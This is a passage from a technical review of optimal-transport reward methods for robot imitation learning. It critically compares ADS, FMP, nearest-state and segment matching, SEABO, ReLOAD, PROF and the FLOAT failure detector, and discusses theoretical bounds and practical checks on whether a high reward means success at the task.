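2. Find the longest increasing sequence that remains after deleting some of the numbers. Here it is 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 (or 1, 2, 4, 6, 7), with a length of 5.
3. Calculate the same length for pairs of expert demonstrations and take the lowest value.
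4. If the agent's best match over the first k + 1 steps reaches 90% of that value, increase k by one.

It then sets γ = 0.2^(1/k), so that a reward k steps ahead counts a fifth as much as an immediate one. This gives 0.85 for k = 10, 0.92 for k = 20 and 0.98 for k = 100. In the basketball example, an agent still working on the 20-step grasp would have a γ of at most 0.92, low enough to favour lifting the ball.

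Liu and colleagues tested ADS on nine Meta-World tasks, using ten video demonstrations per task, no expert actions and eight seeds. ADS had the highest final success rate on seven tasks and learned faster on eight, so the abstract's claim that it significantly outperforms other methods "across all tasks" is too strong. On the basketball task, the discount factor levelled off while the arm was learning to grasp and lift the ball, then rose again, as intended.

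ADS also did better than four fixed discount factors and generally better than two preset schedules that rose from 0.9 to 0.99. Gradually revealing more of the demonstration helped too, but less. If this method underestimates the agent's progress, the agent gets no reward for trying the next part, whereas a low discount factor only reduces that reward.

Adding ADS to an adversarial method improved it on five of the nine tasks, so progress dependency isn't specific to transport.

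### A mixed result in a second test

Fu and colleagues also included ADS in their TemporalOT comparison, which used only two demonstrations per task and five seeds. The table gives success rates in percent for plain transport with different discount factors.

| Task | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 | ADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 0.0 | 76.6 | 42.2 |
| Stick-push | 0.0 | 48.8 | 20.0 |
| Lever-pull | 15.4 | 35.6 | 21.2 |
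| Hand-insert | 29.0 | 11.2 | 35.0 |
| Window-open | 54.0 | 22.4 | 43.6 |
| Average of all nine | 27.8 | 35.5 | 35.9 |

ADS beat the usual discount factor of 0.99 on eight tasks. But on basketball, stick-push and lever-pull, a constant 0.9 did considerably better than ADS. The spread of ADS's stick-push results is consistent with one run that always succeeded and four that never did, so ADS doesn't reliably get past the difficult early step.

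One possible reason is that the progress check compares demonstrations with each other. With two demonstrations, it has only one pair to compare, and if those two match poorly, the threshold is too low and γ rises too soon. The check doesn't work with a single demonstration.

For tasks that depend on an early grasp, a fixed γ of 0.9 is easy to try first. ADS makes more sense when there are several demonstrations and their hard steps come at different times. Neither changes what the reward measures, so prioritizing the early steps won't help if the encoder's features don't capture the ball.

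### Averaged motions that cancel out

Training can also fail when a method turns the transport plan into a single target. Suppose a walking robot's current motion matches many moments in a demonstration. The method might average what the expert did next at those moments, weighted by the plan, and reward the robot for getting close to that average.

But the matched moments may come from different phases of the stride. If the expert's knee turns at +2 radians per second in half of these moments and −2 in the other half, the average is 0. The forward speed is the same in both halves, so averaging doesn't change it. The target is then a body that moves forward with its legs nearly still.

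*Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (September 2026) measured this effect on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Averaging removed 87% to 90% of the leg velocity but left a forward speed of about 0.85 m/s. The plan was spread almost evenly over the 256 expert samples, with the effective number of matches between 218 and 240. These measurements come from the first attempts of an untrained policy, so the averages might be less extreme later in training.

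Over-smoothed transport plans favour states in the middle for a similar reason. If the cost is squared distance and the matching weights are fixed, a state's average cost to its matched expert states equals its squared distance to their mean plus a constant.

### How a learned potential avoids the middle

The method in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, FMP, replaces the averaged target with a potential, a function that gives every motion a score. Leaving out a correction for how the learner's own motions are distributed, the score of a motion x is

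A(x) = ε log Σⱼ wⱼ exp((bⱼ − ½‖x − yⱼ‖²) / ε)

where the yⱼ are expert motions, the wⱼ are their equal weights and the bⱼ come from solving the transport problem. When ε is small, the closest expert motions dominate the sum, so x scores well by being close to any one of them.

In the knee example, with ε = 1 and both b's equal to 0, a velocity of 0 scores −2 and a velocity of +2 or −2 scores about −0.69, so the average is now a low point between two peaks. For two motions at −a and +a, the midpoint is a low point only if ε is less than a², which is 4 here. FMP sets ε to about a tenth of the median cost.

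Before each policy update, FMP trains a neural network to approximate this score, including the correction. It fits the network to the score's value and slope at motions the robot has just made. It also trains the network along straight lines from those motions to matched expert motions, a technique called flow matching. These lines cover motions the robot hasn't tried but may need to pass through as it improves.

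When the network was fitted on a robot standing still and tested on walking, its scores correlated at 0.90 with the reference scores. Without training along the lines, the correlation was 0.46.

FMP changes its scoring rule after every batch of attempts and rescales the rewards so that the median motion always gets a reward of 1, however good the policy has become. It holds the reward fixed during each update and trains the policy only on fresh attempts, which avoids the problems a changing reward would cause with a replay buffer.

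### Results on the Unitree G1

The researchers trained the robot on one short walking clip for 50 million steps with each method. They compared FMP with a reward based on the averaged target and with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a widely used method that trains a classifier to recognise the demonstrated motion. Training and testing started either from poses in the demonstration or from a fixed standing pose. They measured leg movement relative to the expert's and counted falls in 1,024 attempts of up to ten seconds.

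| Start | Reward | Speed (m/s) | Leg movement | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | FMP | 0.73 | 1.12 | 0 |
| Demonstration | AMP | 0.48 | 1.04 | 3 |
| Demonstration | Averaged target | 0.00 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Standing | FMP | 0.34 | 0.75 | 129 |
| Standing | FMP without the lines | 0.15 | 0.70 | 243 |
| Standing | AMP | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Standing | Averaged target | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0 |

With the averaged target, the robot stood still whether it started from the demonstration's poses or from standing, as expected from the cancelled leg movement. AMP learned to walk from the demonstration's poses but not from standing. Of the three main methods, only FMP walked from both, though it fell in about one in eight attempts from standing.

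Each row comes from one training run. Reinforcement learning results often vary widely between random seeds, so the smaller gaps could be chance. For example, starting from the demonstration's poses, a simpler version of FMP that fitted only the scores walked at 0.78 m/s, slightly faster than the full method.

The comparison doesn't show why the other rewards failed either. The averaged-target reward scored only the latest frame of motion, while FMP scored ten frames together. AMP's failure from standing fits the argument about non-overlapping distributions, but the paper says its tests can't establish this as the only cause. The researchers didn't test a physical robot or a second motion, and they didn't compare FMP with PWIL or WAIL.

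## Testing transport against simpler matching rules

Solving a transport problem for every trajectory is justified only if the resulting rewards train better policies than a simpler rule would. Dong and colleagues tested this by replacing the transport plan with rules that need only a few lines of code. They posted the study in June 2025 as *Is Optimal Transport Necessary for Inverse Reinforcement Learning?* and presented a retitled revision in August 2026. They now conclude that closeness to the demonstration is enough for offline learning, but that online learning also needs some information about timing. Their results support the offline claim better than the online one.

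### Two rules without a transport plan

The simplest rule scores each learner state by its distance to the nearest expert state:

r(sₜ) = − minⱼ c(sₜ, eⱼ)

This rule ignores time, and any number of learner states can match the same expert state.

Segment matching adds a rough constraint on timing. It cuts the demonstration into as many consecutive segments as the learner has states, then measures the distance from learner state t to the nearest expert state in segment t. If the demonstration is shorter than the attempt, it matches all the leftover learner states with the expert's last state.

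Suppose the expert visits positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a line, divided into the segments {0, 1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}, and each learner visits three positions. The table gives the average cost per learner state under the two simple rules, and the total transport cost.

| Learner | Nearest state | Segments | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows roughly (0, 1.8, 3.8) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Never moves (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
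| Goes backwards (3.8, 1.8, 0) | 0.13 | 2.33 | 0.63 |

Nearest-state matching gives the top rank to the learner that never moves. Transport ranks that learner last, but doesn't distinguish a learner that moves forwards from one that moves backwards. Segment matching ranks all three learners correctly. It also works when the demonstration was recorded at a different constant speed, but a pause by the expert causes the same problem for it as for TemporalOT's mask.

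Simpler matching rules save little computation with one demonstration, but the saving grows as demonstrations are added. With 20 demonstrations, Dong and colleagues needed 48 minutes to label one large maze dataset with plain transport and 58 minutes with TemporalOT, while training the policy took 20 minutes.

### On recorded data, the simple rules keep up

The study's 32 benchmarks are 23 offline datasets from D4RL (nine for locomotion, eight for a simulated hand and six for an ant in a maze) and nine online Meta-World tasks. Each offline test used the best trajectory in the dataset as its only demonstration. The main tests used ten random seeds. The table gives total scores with Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), the algorithm used in the main OTR experiments.

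| Datasets | Plain transport | TemporalOT | Segments | Nearest state | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 661.6 | 695.3 | 708.7 | 679.3 | 709.1 |
| Simulated hand | 137.1 | 139.9 | 133.7 | 129.0 | 147.9 |
| Ant mazes | 385.2 | 382.7 | 383.9 | 403.9 | 390.3 |

Behaviour cloning alone totals 128.8 on the hand tasks, so none of the four rewards adds much there. The crudest matching rule does best on the mazes.

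Plain transport's last place on locomotion is weaker evidence against it than it appears. Segment matching leads it by 47 points, but 39 of those come from two datasets recorded while a hopper and a walker were still learning. Plain transport's scores on these two varied a lot between seeds, averaging 65.6 and 53.9. Luo and colleagues got 84.8 and 66.0 with the same method, and their locomotion total was 685.6, slightly above the nearest-state result here. Nearest-state matching seems to do about as well as plain transport on this data, which still counts against plain transport because it has to solve an optimisation problem for every trajectory.

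### The learner matters more than the matching rule

Dong and colleagues repeated the locomotion tests with a different distance and with two other offline algorithms, TD3+BC and ReBRAC. TD3+BC adds a behaviour-cloning term to an actor-critic method. ReBRAC refines this by also adding a penalty to the critic for actions unlike those in the data.

| Learner and distance | Plain transport | TemporalOT | Segments | Nearest state | True reward |
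|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, cosine | 661.6 | 695.3 | 708.7 | 679.3 | 709.1 |
| IQL, Euclidean | 698.2 | 660.2 | 690.5 | 692.3 | 709.1 |
| ReBRAC, tuned | 752.5 | 759.1 | 758.9 | 758.1 | 796.2 |
| ReBRAC, default settings | 728.6 | 731.4 | 680.4 | 748.4 | 796.2 |
| TD3+BC | 631.2 | 647.3 | 599.4 | 601.9 | 682.9 |

No matching rule scores best in every row of the table. Switching IQL from cosine to Euclidean distance moves plain transport from last place to first and TemporalOT from second to last. With TD3+BC, both transport methods score higher than both simple rules. The gap between the best and worst rules within any row is at most 68 points, whereas replacing TD3+BC with tuned ReBRAC raises every rule's total by more than 110.

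After tuning, the four rules score within seven points of each other, but this tuning is hard to reproduce in practice. For each dataset and reward, the researchers tried up to 25 combinations of two settings and kept the best. Choosing the best presumably requires the true score, which people who train from demonstrations often don't have. With ReBRAC's default settings, which had been tuned for the true reward, segment matching scored 2.4 on one cheetah dataset, compared with 44.5 after tuning.

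The discount factor caused a similar problem in the mazes. ReBRAC normally uses 0.999 there, so that a single reward at the goal can influence early decisions. All four imitation rewards failed with that value because they give a reward at every step, and the researchers had to lower it to 0.99. Even then, plain transport totalled 482 across the six mazes and two pen-turning datasets and segment matching totalled 473, compared with 657 for the true reward. The two rules performed about equally and neither came close to the true reward, though these runs used only three seeds.

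### SEABO: nearest neighbours among transitions

A nearest-neighbour reward had done well before this study. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *SEABO*, look up each recorded transition (a state, the action taken and the next state) in the demonstration and measure its Euclidean distance d to the closest one. On the locomotion data, the reward is

r = exp(−0.5 d / |A|)

where |A| is again the number of dimensions in an action. A search tree finds the closest transition without checking all of them, and labels a million transitions in about a minute without a graphics card. The method also works on scattered fragments of recordings, which a transport plan between whole trajectories can't use.

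With one demonstration and IQL, SEABO totalled 713.3 on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 692.4 for the true reward and 675.8 for OTR, which Lyu and colleagues modified to include actions. When the demonstrations contained no actions, SEABO still led OTR by 707.6 to 685.6. It also led in the mazes (400.8 to 384.0) and on the simulated hand (153.6 to 122.2), although most of the lead on the hand came from a single pen-turning dataset.

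Besides using a different matching rule from OTR, SEABO also compares next states and rescales its rewards differently. Such details can affect scores a great deal. With TD3+BC, SEABO totalled 723.5 and the nearest-state rule in Dong and colleagues' study totalled 601.9. The gap between these two versions of nearest-neighbour matching is larger than the gap between transport and either simple rule in any row of the table above.

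SEABO's results also depended on its search software. A second exact search method gave almost the same total, 712.1, but a popular approximate one gave 386.4. An approximate search should usually find neighbours nearly as close, so a drop this large may come from a difference in how the software returns distances.

### Later rivals

Chaudhary and Behera (2025) dropped explicit matching in *From Novelty to Imitation*. In their method, ReLOAD, a neural network with fixed random weights turns each transition into a vector. A second network learns to predict those vectors, but only for the expert's transitions. Its predictions should be good for transitions like the expert's and poor for others, so the reward is the negative squared prediction error.

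On the nine locomotion datasets, ReLOAD, which does not use transport, totalled 733.2 and OTR totalled 685.6. AILOT, which solves a transport problem in a learned space, totalled 732.8. A better representation therefore seems to account for more of the progress since OTR than dropping transport does.

ReLOAD's learner also used a temperature of 6, which favours high-value actions more strongly than the temperature of 3 that Dong and colleagues list for OTR's code. This difference may explain some of ReLOAD's lead over OTR.

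Chaudhary and Behera also tried transport on ReLOAD's own vectors. This version scored a total of 414.2 across the six mazes, compared with 424.7 for plain ReLOAD and 396.2 for OTR. Scores on individual mazes varied by 8 to 19 points between seeds, so the difference between the two ReLOAD versions could easily be chance. At least in these mazes, transport had no measurable benefit once the vectors were good.

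Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, object to the assumption behind all these methods, that behaviour closer to the demonstration deserves more reward. They argue that good behaviour can vary and one demonstration shows only one version of it. They had the language model GPT-4o write reward code from a task description and one expert trajectory. Their system keeps the code that most consistently ranks the expert trajectory above both the dataset's trajectories and noisy copies of the expert trajectory. PROF's total score on locomotion was 724.8, against 713.3 for SEABO and 675.8 for OTR with actions. On one hopper dataset, however, PROF scored 65.9 and OTR scored 74.2. Sun and colleagues suggest that imitation works better there because the dataset contains few kinds of success. PROF also uses a written task description, so the differences in score can't be attributed to the matching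 rule alone.

### Does timing matter more with more demonstrations?

Dong and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 20, using IQL. Plain transport and nearest-state matching got worse with more demonstrations, and the rules that use timing held up better.

One explanation for this is that the researchers picked demonstrations from each dataset in order of true return, so the twentieth was worse than the first. More demonstrations also give a mediocre trajectory more chances to match something in them. A rule that ignores timing adds still more chances, because any moment can match any other.

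Other tests don't show the decline. Lyu and colleagues report that going from one demonstration to ten raised OTR's locomotion total from 685.6 to 694.2 and SEABO's from 713.3 to 716.1. In Chaudhary and Behera's comparison, OTR totalled 690.6 with five demonstrations. These tests cover only locomotion and stop at ten demonstrations, so they don't directly contradict the result for 20. They suggest that using a few good demonstrations of the same kind of movement does no harm, even without timing information.

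### Online, nearest-state matching collapses

The online tests followed Fu and colleagues' TemporalOT experiments, with the same nine robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, two video demonstrations per task and five seeds. Because attempts had a fixed length, segment matching simply compared each step with the same step of the demonstration. Its success rates, in percent, added up to 413.4 over the nine tasks. Smoothing the rewards over neighbouring steps raised the total to 439.5.

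The researchers also tried a sliding window, which matches each learner state to the nearest expert state within ten steps of the same moment. TemporalOT's mask has the same width, and both methods compare short stretches of video instead of single frames. The sliding window is therefore close to TemporalOT without the transport plan, and four of the results fit into a small table of summed success rates:

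| | No limit on timing | Within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest state | 0 | 438.0 |
| Transport plan | 391.9 | 449.6 |

When timing is limited, the transport plan adds about 12 percentage points in total over nine tasks, or just over one per task. When timing is not limited, the agent learns only if it uses the transport plan.

Plain transport uses no timing information, yet it reached 87% of TemporalOT's total and about twice the total from training on the true reward. Dong and colleagues therefore understate its performance when they conclude that temporal correspondence is "essential online". Of the 58 points between plain transport and TemporalOT, 44 come from the door lock and basketball tasks, where plain transport's results varied widely between seeds. The basketball average of 73.9%, with a standard deviation of 35.6, is about what four successful runs and one failure would produce.

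TemporalOT beat plain transport by almost 26 percentage points on average in Fu and colleagues' original tests, but by only about six in Dong and colleagues' comparison. Dong and colleagues had to record new demonstrations for most of the tasks and noticed that some were flawed, which may explain part of the difference. All the methods they compared used the same recordings.

### Every expert state has to be accounted for

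The small example at the start suggests why nearest-state matching fails online. The arm begins each attempt roughly where the expert began, so an arm that does nothing stays close to the demonstration's first frame and earns nearly the highest possible reward. Moving can lower the reward, because an unskilled arm strays from the expert's path. In the example, roughly following the expert gives a matching cost of 0.13 per state, while standing still gives a cost of zero. The study doesn't describe what the failed arms did, but this reward doesn't favor leaving the starting position.

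A transport plan removes this option because its column totals require every expert state to be matched. A learner that stays at the start is therefore matched to the rest of the route as well, which lowers its reward. A time window removes the option by excluding the early expert states from matching as the attempt goes on. Either restriction is enough to make the arm move, so adding the other brings little improvement.

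In offline learning, the dataset limits how the learner can exploit flaws in the reward, because the learner chooses among recorded actions. If the recordings show a hopper that hops well, hops badly or falls over, the reward only has to rank those behaviours. Standing at the start for a whole attempt may score perfectly under nearest-state matching, but a learner that stays close to the data can't choose it unless the data contain it.

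This protection could fail on a log from a real robot if the log includes long stretches in which the arm sits idle at its starting position. Nearest-state matching would give those stretches the highest rewards, and the offline learner could then copy them. D4RL's locomotion data hardly test this case because they come from policies that were trained to run. Before using a nearest-state reward on a new dataset, engineers should check how it scores any idle stretches.

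### What the sufficiency theorem proves

Dong and colleagues support their offline results with a theorem that bounds how much worse a policy can perform when trained on nearest-state labels instead of transport labels. The theorem assumes a finite, deterministic environment and a learner that is penalized for departing from the policy that generated the data. Since a transport label depends on the whole trajectory, the theorem uses its average over all trajectories that contain the same state and action.

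Let Δ be this average transport label minus the nearest-state label, and let ρ be the share of a pair's occurrences in the data where the two kinds of label differ. Then

J(transport) − J(nearest) ≤ [E_data(ρΔ) − E_nearest(ρΔ) − αD] / (1 − γ) + sampling error

J is a policy's return. E_data averages over the behaviour in the dataset, and E_nearest averages over the behaviour of the policy trained on nearest-state labels. D measures how much that policy differs from the behaviour in the dataset, and α is the strength of the penalty on that difference.

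The distance to the nearest expert state never exceeds the average distance under a transport plan. If both rewards are rescaled in the same way, nearest-state labels are therefore at least as high as transport labels, and Δ is zero or negative. If the trained policy visits overrated states about as often as the dataset does, the averages of Δ under the policy and the dataset cancel. If the policy moves towards the most overrated states, such as the start of the demonstration, the bound allows a larger loss. This matches the contrast between offline and online learning, although the theorem covers only the offline case.

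The theorem gives a weak guarantee because J treats the averaged transport reward as the true reward. A small difference in J means that the two policies imitate about equally well as measured by transport, but both could still fail at the task.

The proof also contains an extra term of 1/(1 − γ) that the stated bound leaves out. Rewards in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so this term alone equals the largest possible difference in return between two policies, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. A footnote proposes combining the term with the penalty to get (1 − αD)/(1 − γ), but the result rules out very little unless αD is large. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying where nearest-state labels could fail than for establishing that they are reliable.

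## Checking that a high reward means success at the task

Two policies can be equally close to an expert in transport distance and both fail at the task. A theorem connects transport distance to task reward, but only if the task reward changes gradually from one state to the next, so it doesn't cover the many robot tasks whose reward jumps from 0 to 1.

### What the theorem promises

Suppose the task reward R depends only on the state and changes by at most L per unit of distance. The average task rewards of expert and learner then differ by at most L times the Wasserstein distance W, as the transport plan showed earlier. The same bound follows in three steps from Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, the definition of W that critic-based methods such as WAIL use:

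1. Divide R by L, which makes it 1-Lipschitz.
2. Its averages over the two sets of states therefore differ by at most W, because W is the maximum over all such functions.
3. Multiply by L. The average task rewards differ by at most L × W.

For discounted returns J, replace the recorded states with the occupancy measures ρ_E and ρ_L and divide by 1 − γ:

|J_E − J_L| ≤ L W(ρ_E, ρ_L) / (1 − γ)

Fan and Ramadge (2020) prove this version in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. It multiplies the per-step gap by 100 when γ = 0.99. The distance also has to include actions if the task reward depends on them.

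We can't tighten the bound without knowing more about the task, because some reward with the same L reaches it. Xiao and colleagues build on this connection. If we know only how fast the expert's reward can change, minimising the Wasserstein distance protects the learner against the worst case.

The theorem requires a smooth reward but not smooth dynamics, a weaker condition, as *How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024) notes. This matters for robots because, as Fan and Ramadge point out, a small push to a leg can make a robot fall and lose a lot of future reward. The value of a state can therefore change abruptly even when the reward doesn't. This is a problem for guarantees derived from small errors in the learner's actions. One known condition for them, which *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) discusses and tries to relax, is γL_p(1 + L_π)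 < 1. Here L_p limits how much the dynamics can amplify small differences, and L_π does the same for the policy. With γ = 0.99, L_p has to stay below about 1.01 even if the policy ignores the state. The occupancy bound doesn't need this condition, because a fall already shows up as a large transport distance.

### A near miss

Suppose the task is to reach exactly 2, with a task reward of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The expert visits 0, 1 and 2. The learner visits 0, 1 and 1.99, so it fails. The Wasserstein distance between their visited states is 0.01/3, or about 0.003, but the average task reward is ⅓ for the expert and 0 for the learner.

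The bound holds here only if L is at least 100. If the learner misses by 0.001 instead, L has to be at least 1,000, and no finite L works for every possible miss. A large L also makes the bound useless for other learners. With L = 100, the bound allows a learner that stops at 1.5 to fall short by up to 16.7, although the gap can't exceed 1.

A graded reward works much better. Suppose the reward is 1 at position 2 and falls linearly to 0 at a distance of 0.1. Then L = 10 and the learner earns 0.9 for its last state. The gap in average reward is 0.1/3, which equals the bound.

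Another argument works for success-or-failure tasks with some tolerance. Suppose any position within 0.1 of position 2 counts as success. In a plan with total cost W, at most W/0.1 of the mass travels farther than 0.1. For the learner at 1.99, this bound is 0.033. The expert's final state has a mass of ⅓, so most of that mass must come from learner states within the tolerance, which means the learner succeeded.

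On a realistic task, this argument holds only if the learner matches the expert very closely. For a demonstration of 100 steps with a tolerance of 1 cm, the learner's average distance from the expert must be below 0.1 mm if only the last step shows success. If the expert holds the final position for 20 of the 100 steps, the limit rises to 2 mm. Recording a longer hold at the goal is therefore an easy way to give success more weight, as long as the reward handles pauses properly.

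### What else breaks the guarantee

The distance in the bound has to be the true Wasserstein distance or an overestimate of it. This rules out cosine costs, because they can be zero between different states.

A Sinkhorn plan with the right row and column totals never has a lower cost than the optimal plan, so the bound still holds with the Sinkhorn cost. But heavy smoothing makes the bound very loose. In the earlier three-state example, full smoothing gives a perfect imitator a cost of 0.89, so the bound allows a gap of 0.89L even though the actual gap is zero.

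Subtracting the self-costs fixes the ranking, but the result can be smaller than the true distance, which makes it unsafe to use in the bound. The learner at position 1 has a debiased cost of 0.22, although its true distance from the expert is 0.67. If the task reward is the distance from position 1, then L = 1, the expert averages ⅔ and the learner averages 0. This gap is three times what a bound based on 0.22 would allow. A poorly trained critic can cause the same problem by underestimating the maximum that defines the distance.

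The number of recordings also matters, because the discounted bound concerns the distributions that policies produce over many attempts, while engineers usually have only a few trajectories. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) describes how sampled distributions approach the true one in Wasserstein distance, and finds a "curse of dimensionality" that seems unavoidable. As a rough illustration, if evenly spaced points cover a d-dimensional cube, halving the spacing takes 2ᵈ times as many points. That is 8 times as many in three dimensions, about 1,000 times in ten, and about 10³³ times for the 111 entries in the simulated ant's state. Real motion requires fewer samples because the joints move together, so the states fill far fewer than 111 dimensions.

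According to *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures* (2026), dependent samples, such as the consecutive states of a trajectory, also have this problem. The paper studies the sliced distance, which averages over one-dimensional projections and converges at a rate that doesn't depend on the dimension. The sliced distance can't simply replace the Wasserstein distance, because it can be small when the Wasserstein distance is large. For example, shifting every state by one unit in a 111-dimensional space moves the states by an average of only about 0.08 units along a random line.

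Two recordings of the same expert are some distance apart, and these expert-to-expert distances are worth measuring first. If a learner's distance from the demonstrations is already within that range, a further decrease may only mean that the learner has copied one recording's quirks.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the task reward depends on one state at a time. Huey and colleagues point out that this is false for tasks with ordered steps, where the reward depends on what has already happened. For these tasks, even a transport distance of zero doesn't guarantee success. Adding a record of the completed steps to the state makes the theorem apply again, but someone has to build a detector for each step and decide how much to penalize a missed one.

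### Closeness doesn't reveal what the expert wanted

A demonstration rarely shows which of its parts mattered for the task. Suppose the expert visits positions 0, 1 and 2. One learner visits 0, 1 and 1.5, and another visits 0, 0.5 and 2. Both have a transport cost of ⅙. If the expert wanted to reach 2, only the second learner succeeded. If the expert wanted to press a button at 1 and then move out of the way, only the first did. The demonstration fits both goals, so we can't determine which learner did better from any distance computed from the demonstration alone.

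*Understanding Reward Ambiguity Through Optimal Transport Theory in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baheri, 2023) uses optimal transport to measure the differences among a set of reward functions that all explain the same expert's behavior. The method maps each reward function to a probability distribution and measures ambiguity as the average Wasserstein distance between pairs of these distributions. The reward with the smallest total distance to the others, called the centroid, serves as a representative. Baheri argues that ambiguity grows with the number of state-action pairs.

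The result depends heavily on the map, which Baheri leaves open. One simple choice is to divide a reward's values by their total. A reward of 1 at position 2 and 0 at positions 0 and 1 then becomes a distribution with all its mass at 2. A reward equal to the position becomes masses of 0, ⅓ and ⅔, at a Wasserstein distance of ⅓ from the first. Adding 1 to the first reward at every position doesn't change the best behaviour if all attempts are equally long, but the masses become ¼, ¼ and ½, at a distance of ¾ from the original distribution. An equivalent reward is therefore farther away than one with different priorities. Zhu and colleagues note more generally that the measure depends on the representation, and that adding a potential to the reward can change the measure unless the map rules that out.

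One of Baheri's theorems also states that the inferred reward converges to the expert's true reward as demonstrations accumulate. This can't hold in general, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour, and more demonstrations of that behaviour can't distinguish between them. The proof infers that two reward functions are equal because their expected rewards are equal, and this ambiguity makes that inference invalid. Baheri acknowledges that the framework still needs empirical testing.

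Checking whether a high transport reward means success at the task requires information from outside the demonstration. Often the easiest way to get it is to have someone label a few attempts as successes or failures.

### Four checks

The first check extends the earlier timing tests by scoring more edited copies of the demonstration, including a near miss. Suppose the expert visits 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the task is to reach 4. Plain transport gives these costs:

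| Copy | Outcome | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | Failure | 0 |
| Ends at 3.9 | Failure | 0.02 |
| Middle three states shifted by 0.3 | Success | 0.18 |
| Stalls at 2 | Failure | 0.60 |

Only the stalled copy ranks where it should, below the success. The reversed copy gets a perfect score because the reward ignores the order of events. The near miss's score shows that the reward gives too little weight to the final position compared with harmless variation along the way. If a stalled copy scored well, the reward might not require the learner to cover the whole demonstration, or a long pause might dominate the recording. When the reward is computed from images, the near miss needs a new recording, for example with the block placed just beside the target.

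The second check is to plot the transport plan for a few attempts, with the learner's time on one axis and the expert's on the other. A band along the diagonal means the two made their movements in the same order and at a similar pace. If the plan is nearly uniform, the smoothing is too strong. Mass far from the diagonal means the plan matches moments from different stages of the task, which is fine for a repeated stride but may indicate a problem in assembly. Plotting each step's cost also helps. If the arm drops the block at step 40 and the cost doesn't rise from that step on, either the distance doesn't reflect the block's state or the plan assigns the penalty to other steps.

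The third check compares the scores of known successes and failures. A simple summary is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success scores higher. Ten of each give 100 pairs, and a useless score gets about 50%. The failures should include near misses, since almost any score can separate a success from an arm that never moves. Engineers should repeat this check on attempts from the policy they are training. Training pushes the policy toward whatever scores well, so it may produce high-scoring failures that weren't in the first batch.

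The last check is to rescore the same attempts with a different encoder. If the ranking changes a lot, the original ranking probably reflects details that one encoder picks up, such as lighting or the pose of the arm. Agreement between the rankings is weaker evidence, because both encoders can miss the same small object. A more direct test is to paint the object out of the images and rescore them. If the scores barely change, the reward doesn't depend on the object.

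### Can transport cost detect a failing robot?

*ARMADA* (October 2025, revised 2026) provides direct evidence on whether transport cost tracks success on real robots. Its failure detector, FLOAT, uses the policy's image encoder to compare images from the current attempt with each expert demonstration. The FLOAT index is the lowest of the resulting transport costs. When the index passes a threshold, the system calls a person to help.

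The threshold is a high percentile of the index over successful attempts. The researchers started with 50 demonstrations per task. In each round they ran 30 attempts to set the threshold, froze it, and tested it on 30 more. They counted an attempt as a failure if the robot didn't finish within a time limit.

The paper reports an average accuracy of nearly 95% over four tasks, more than 20 percentage points above the best earlier detector. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failures that triggered an alarm and the share of successes that didn't. The paper gives detailed figures for two of the tasks. "Nearest frames" measures the distance from the current image to the 50 most similar demonstration images, and the third method uses a measure of uncertainty learned from single steps.

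| Task | Method | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a mug | FLOAT | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Hang a mug | Nearest frames | 71% | 32% | 52% |
| Hang a mug | Uncertainty | 36% | 92% | 64% |
| Pour marbles | FLOAT | 98% | 91% | 95% |
| Pour marbles | Nearest frames | 87% | 43% | 65% |
| Pour marbles | Uncertainty | 43% | 96% | 70% |

These figures are hard to square with the headline. Even with perfect scores on the other two tasks, the average would be 93.7%.

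The 80% mug result is also less useful in practice than it sounds. If the robot fails in 10 of 100 attempts, FLOAT catches about eight of the failures but also raises about 16 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false.

FLOAT outperforms the nearest-frame method, which suggests that comparing whole sequences helps, since one odd image doesn't necessarily mean the attempt is failing. But the two methods differ in more than the transport plan. Testing nearest-frame distances averaged over the whole attempt would show whether the plan is needed, but the researchers don't report such a test.

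FLOAT makes the same kinds of errors as transport rewards. It raised a false alarm when the robot took unusually long to grasp the mug but then hung it successfully, and it was slow to detect a subtle failure early in another attempt.

FLOAT's formulas are risky to implement as printed. They use cosine similarity as the cost, which would give good matches a high cost, and they adjust the threshold in the wrong direction after a missed failure. They also compare an unfinished attempt with complete demonstrations. For the five-position demonstration above, a perfect attempt would have an index of 1.5 when it had only reached position 1, and 0 at the end. A threshold based on finished attempts would therefore trigger an alarm almost immediately. FLOAT raised no alarm at 97% of the steps before a failure on the mug task and 99% on the marbles task, so the actual code presumably handles unfinished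 attempts differently, perhaps by trimming the demonstrations.

The results have a more basic limit as evidence about rewards, because the failures came from policies trained to copy actions, not to lower the FLOAT index. Training a policy to lower the index would reward failures that look like successes. The results show that transport cost can separate ordinary failures from successes when the encoder suits the task, but they don't show that it would still do so if a policy were trained to lower it.

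In *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026) use the FLOAT index, with one minus the cosine similarity as the cost, to decide when a robot in training should get help from an AI agent. Their threshold is the 95th percentile of the distances between expert demonstrations. Setting it requires no test attempts, but about one demonstration in 20 would exceed it. Calls for help stopped by the 45th attempt at inserting a USB plug and had nearly stopped by about the 100th attempt at hanging a decorative knot. A useful index should trigger fewer calls as the policy improves, but the paper doesn't report how many of the calls were warranted. For the reward, they trained a separate classifier to recognise success instead of using the index. This makes sense for a plug that needs sub-millimetre accuracy.

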